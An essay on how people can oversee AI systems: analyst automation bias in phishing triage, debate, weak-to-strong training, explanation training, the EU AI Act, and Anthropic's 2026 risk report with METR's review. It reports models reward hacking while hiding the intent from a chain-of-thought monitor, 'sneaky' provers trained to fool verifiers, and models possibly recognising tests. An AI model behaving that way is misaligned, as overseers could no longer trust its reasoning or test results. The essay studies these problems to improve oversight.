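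Whether a person's final say helps may depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73% of the time, and people were right 55% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

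Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. The same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted the data for it. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the person and the AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. They did better when they handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and doesn't establish the cause.

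Closing or escalating an alert is a choice between fixed options, the kind of task where combinations of people and AI did badly. But average accuracy doesn't measure how serious each mistake is, which can matter most in security. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent a mistake that would shut down a hospital.

### Analysts checking an AI

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a control group worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible justification.

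| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analyst caught the attack | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analyst wrongly flagged the email | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | Analyst cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows a large automation bias among professionals. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack more than twice as often as the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages are based on about fifty decisions per group, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. There was no clear difference for wrong "malicious" verdicts, which is why Bono says the analysts did not rubber-stamp them.

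The numbers also show what a rule requiring approval would achieve. Suppose the agent flags 100 emails and is right about 80 of them, as in the trial. If nothing happens until an analyst agrees, then:

attacks stopped: 88% of 80 ≈ 70

harmless emails blocked: 54% of 20 ≈ 11

Requiring a person's approval spares about 9 harmless emails from mistaken action but lets through about 10 attacks that the agent had caught. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because missed attacks do more harm. By that standard, requiring approval makes things worse. It would make things better if a mistaken action did much more harm than a missed attack, as disconnecting a hospital's records might.

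The agent also clears some attacks. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, it clears roughly 740 emails for every 100 it flags, including 20 attacks. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag around 100 harmless emails. Analysts working like the control group would catch about 17 but wrongly flag around 250. Bono concludes that it isn't worth having people read what the agent has cleared. That is reasonable for routine phishing, but less so for an organisation where one successful attack could be a disaster.

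Banstola's group studied analysts doing their real work with an AI assistant that did the lookups and drafted a report, while a person still decided whether to close the ticket. In the study's last four months, when other analysts could choose to use the assistant, they reused its output in over 90% of the cases they gave it. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, based partly on their own estimates of how long they took before. The high rate of reuse doesn't prove that the analysts checked carefully, since careless ones would reuse the output too. But use rose after the researchers added screenshots of each lookup and presented the evidence as analysts would have done by hand, so being able to check the work seems to have mattered to them.

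Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) tested Dropzone AI's product in simulated investigations. Analysts who used it were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate than analysts without it. This is good evidence that the AI helps analysts, but the study didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether analysts improve on the AI.

### When sign-off is a check, and when it only assigns blame

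Sign-off is most valuable when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, such as an unrecorded plan to move a database. The reviewer also needs enough time to use that information, and the action must be able to wait. This supports IANS's recommendation to automate frequent, reversible actions and keep human approval for those that could disrupt operations or do permanent damage. Actions of the second kind are rare enough for a person to think about each one.

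How the software presents a case also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that people rely less blindly on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task oneself. Screenshots of the original evidence, like those in the university's SOC, make checking easier.

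Reviewers also need to stay skilled enough to disagree with the machine. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a study by the automation firm Swimlane in which AI cut repetitive work but limited what analysts learned. If junior analysts never investigate an alert themselves, they seem unlikely to become senior analysts who can tell when the machine is wrong. At Black Hat, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security gave a similar warning about replacing entry-level staff.

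An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are a real check by slipping known mistakes in among the AI's verdicts, as Bono did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. In Prophet's survey, 32% of AI users tested their AI's verdicts against labelled data or staged attacks. Planting mistakes would test the reviewers as well as the AI.

If reviewers catch almost none of the planted mistakes, their approval mainly determines who gets the blame. Banstola and colleagues note that the analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI supplied wrong information. This is fair when the analyst had the evidence and time to check that information. An analyst with 1.2 seconds per decision had neither, so much of the responsibility for a mistake belongs to whoever set that pace.

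## What each view implies for oversight

Removing a reviewer who approves everything doesn't make a system safer unless something else does the reviewer's job. The right replacement depends on what people expect of machine learning. Those who expect it to exceed human understanding need checks that work without that understanding, while those who think people can catch up should be willing to put resources into explanations. If the security firms are right, oversight needs trained staff, good records and somebody with the power to switch the system off.

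### Trusting a method for its record

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism*, the view that a researcher is justified in believing a program's results if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one can follow its steps. Evidence that a program is reliable can come from tests against known solutions and measurements, agreement with other models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

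An overseer who takes this approach mainly tracks how well the system performs. They decide in advance what error rate they will tolerate, compare the system's outputs with other evidence, and withdraw the system if its performance worsens. Doboszewski and Elder apply this idea to the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes and collects data faster than astronomers can analyse it. An image published in 2025 came from observations made in 2021, and machine learning could shorten that delay. Where independent checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the machine learning explainable.

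They are more worried about using neural networks to study the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. Astronomers interpret it using hot-plasma simulations that are themselves hard to understand. A network trained on those simulations could perform perfectly on simulated black holes and still be wrong about the real one.

A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a system has run *n* times without a failure, and each run had the same chance *p* of failing. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

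(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 runs without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such runs. Track records therefore work well for phishing emails, which are plentiful, but badly for catastrophes, because collecting enough data would mean letting them happen.

Even three million runs would help only if future conditions resemble past ones. The clinicians' network that predicted sex from retinal photographs was about eight percentage points less accurate on photographs from another eye centre, even though nobody was trying to fool it, as an attacker would.

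### Letting models check each other

If people can't judge a machine's work, other machines might help them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one way to do this in *AI safety via debate* (2018):

1. Two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question.
2. They take turns making claims and attacking each other's.
3. A person or a weaker model decides who argued better.
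4. Training rewards the winner.

The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so honesty becomes the winning strategy.

A long calculation shows why this could work. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result after a billion steps. The judge asks each of them for the intermediate result at the halfway point. If their answers differ, the disagreement began in the first half; otherwise, it began in the second. Each question halves the disputed section, and since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, 30 questions reduce it to a single step that the judge can check by hand. The judge could settle the dispute in an afternoon, even though nobody could read all billion steps in a lifetime. However, the judge would learn only which answer was right, not why it was right.

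Most arguments don't divide so neatly. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, so that the honest debater may know some step is wrong without being able to find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have the second debater estimate how likely each step is to be true instead of looking for the false one. They prove that an honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates. Their proof doesn't establish whether real arguments meet that condition.

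Experiments have given mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. But these judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. If machines exceed human understanding, the case that matters is a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, and that judge is in a worse position.

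*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how success depends on the gap between overseer and overseen. The study measures the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead expects to score about 10 points out of 11. At that gap, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds was:

| Task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Catching a player who lies in the game Mafia | 13.5% |
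| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Debate had a much better result than the other tasks, but its overseer would still fail nearly half the time, which makes it a weak safeguard. In the backdoor task, which is the closest to computer security, the overseer would fail nine times in ten.

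*Weak-to-strong training* asks something different, whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a teacher who makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model standing in for the human teacher. They first trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The score was:

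gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student is right 75% of the time but could have reached 90%, training recovered half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's potential. GPT-4, trained by a GPT-2-level teacher with a method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which reply a person would prefer. This result is more worrying because developers use such predictions to train models to behave well.

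The student improves on its teacher because it already knows a good deal, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. It will copy the teacher's mistakes if they follow a pattern it can learn. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that much of the gain depends on teacher and student knowing different things. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, so one model may overlook another's mistakes.

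### Paying for explanations

If people can come to understand what machines find, overseers should fund interpretability research, pay experts to work through machine proofs, and train models to show their work in a form that people can follow.

*Prover–verifier training* is an attempt at the last of these. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under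 a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

When the researchers used ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, people checking the solutions in a hurry made nearly twice as many errors as they had before the training. But the prover trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy. DeepSeek gave up much less performance to keep its model's reasoning in one language.

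Whether to give up some accuracy for an answer people can check depends on how the answer will be used. A hospital might prefer a slightly less accurate diagnosis that a doctor can check. A mathematician can use a proof assistant to check the more accurate version first and ask for a readable one later. Training the verifier requires problems with known answers, so the method hasn't been shown to work on problems where nobody knows the answer, which is where overseers need the most help.

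A clear explanation can also be false. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read a second model's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This worked well until they also penalised the second model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of that training, it kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. An overseer who rewards good explanations may therefore get explanations that look good but are misleading.

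Monitors also look for things people can name, such as deception or power-seeking, so they could miss the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues are trying to find. If researchers found one, an overseer could watch it or switch it off before anyone knew what it meant.

A stricter policy is to keep a system out of use until people understand it, but this can delay its benefits. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it works in 1971. The same policy for drugs would have kept aspirin from patients for 72 years, although doctors could see that it relieved pain.

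A simple calculation can show when waiting pays. It is worth delaying if:

chance of a hidden fault × chance that study finds it × harm avoided > benefit lost per month × months of delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of a serious fault, that study would find the fault half the time, and that the harm would cancel out 1,000 months of benefit. Multiplying these gives 5, so up to five months of study is worth the wait. Someone who puts the chance of a fault at 10% would accept up to 50 months. Since nobody can measure that chance for a new kind of model, two reasonable people can agree on the formula and still disagree about how long to study the model.

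Some delay is already happening. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to one that doesn't, so much of the discussion she describes is about how outsiders could verify commitments to slow down.

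### Staff, records and the power to stop

The security firms see oversight mainly as a matter of organisation. Somebody has to record where the training data came from and who labelled it, employ people who know the business, and decide who can overrule or stop the system. The obvious way to fail is to assume that putting a person in the loop is enough to control the system.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a more demanding standard in 2018, *meaningful human control*. As Ratti explains, they developed it in response to a question about autonomous weapons, namely who is responsible when one does wrong. It has two conditions:

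- **Tracking:** the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** its decisions can be traced to the technical and moral understanding of at least some of the people who design or use it.

Security software that meets the tracking condition, by responding to the relevant reasons, would treat a computer running a ventilator differently from an office laptop. The tracing condition requires someone involved to know what the software can do and appreciate what happens to patients if it is wrong. An analyst who clicks "approve" every 1.2 seconds does not help meet either condition.

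Ratti adapts the conditions to science, where the relevant reasons are a field's standards of evidence, and he treats control as a matter of degree. His examples show how an accurate model can still be poorly controlled. A network might classify medical images as cancerous by using non-medical information accidentally left in them. It would be very accurate without tracking anything a doctor cares about. Tracing is easier when experts choose what a model measures, as when psychiatrists select the thickness of the brain's cortex, and harder when the network builds its own features. That gives security firms a reason to keep expert-chosen features even where an end-to-end model catches as much malware.

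Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

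Article 14 does not require an overseer to know what happens inside a network, so it is compatible with machines that exceed human understanding. But it requires much more than a stop button. An employer who gives a reviewer no time to interpret the output can hardly claim that the oversight is effective.

The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and policing, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the first date by 16 months without changing the oversight duty.

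One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of these systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gave the EU more time.

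Article 14 may also give the security firms' argument only limited support. The Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. Most malware detectors will therefore probably fall outside the duty, and the argument for supervising them will need a different basis.

### A test case from Anthropic

A developer's judgement that its own models are safe is a harder case for oversight than any detector. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). The estimate went from "very low" in February to "low".

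Two of the eight claims that make up the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all of their behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, or on the models being too weak to act on it.

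METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

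Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as evidence about the current ones, which is a reliabilist argument. But it concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Either would make past records weaker evidence. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result doesn't show how it will behave in real use. Cotra has a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on them.

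The evidence for the capability argument also goes out of date quickly, because it depends on models being weak and has to be collected again for each stronger one. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

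People who want explanations can fairly say the review supports them. If researchers could establish what a model is aiming at, they would have a reason for confidence that might still hold after the model improves. Interpretability methods cannot yet establish this for a whole model. Someone who favours waiting could conclude that Anthropic should not deploy much stronger models until the case for their safety no longer depends on the limits of their abilities. Someone who fears delay could reply that METR agreed the risk was low.

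The review also shows that human control is limited when the overseer lacks information or power. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. METR saw far more for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still can't check the conclusion. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements based on hidden evidence.

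The same report also discloses a failure that no advance in interpretability would have fixed. Anthropic has classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on its contractors' chats, about 133 million in total. Somebody needed a list of where the classifiers were supposed to run, and the job of checking that they did.

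### Where the advice conflicts, and where it combines

Some of this advice conflicts. Training a model to be readable can reduce its accuracy, which an overseer who trusts records would rather keep. Doboszewski and Elder would spend money on independent checks that others would spend on explanations. A rule that nobody may act before understanding a verdict is too slow to stop an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds. If nobody can understand a system well enough to answer for its decisions, meaningful human control of that system is impossible, however many people approve its actions.

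That last conflict is only partial, because the people in charge can understand a system's limits without understanding how it works. They can know where it was tested, what it tends to miss and how to undo what it does. That knowledge is enough to justify using many systems within those limits, but probably not a model that might behave well only while it is being tested.

The other conflicts become easier once an organisation stops looking for one rule for every decision:

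| Decision | Main check | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a machine's proof | A proof assistant | Confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, and explain the proof later |
| Closing a routine phishing report | A measured record on similar emails | Set the error limit and plant known mistakes |
| Disconnecting a hospital server | A person's approval | Weigh the evidence against the harm to patients |
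| Deploying a more capable model | Several kinds of evidence, with outside reviewers | Delay or refuse if the evidence is too weak |

Using several checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same case only 4% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Goel's finding that models increasingly make similar mistakes therefore matters for oversight by AI, because a second model trained on much the same text may add little to the first. The employee who knows that the database was due to move at three in the morning can add information that neither model has.
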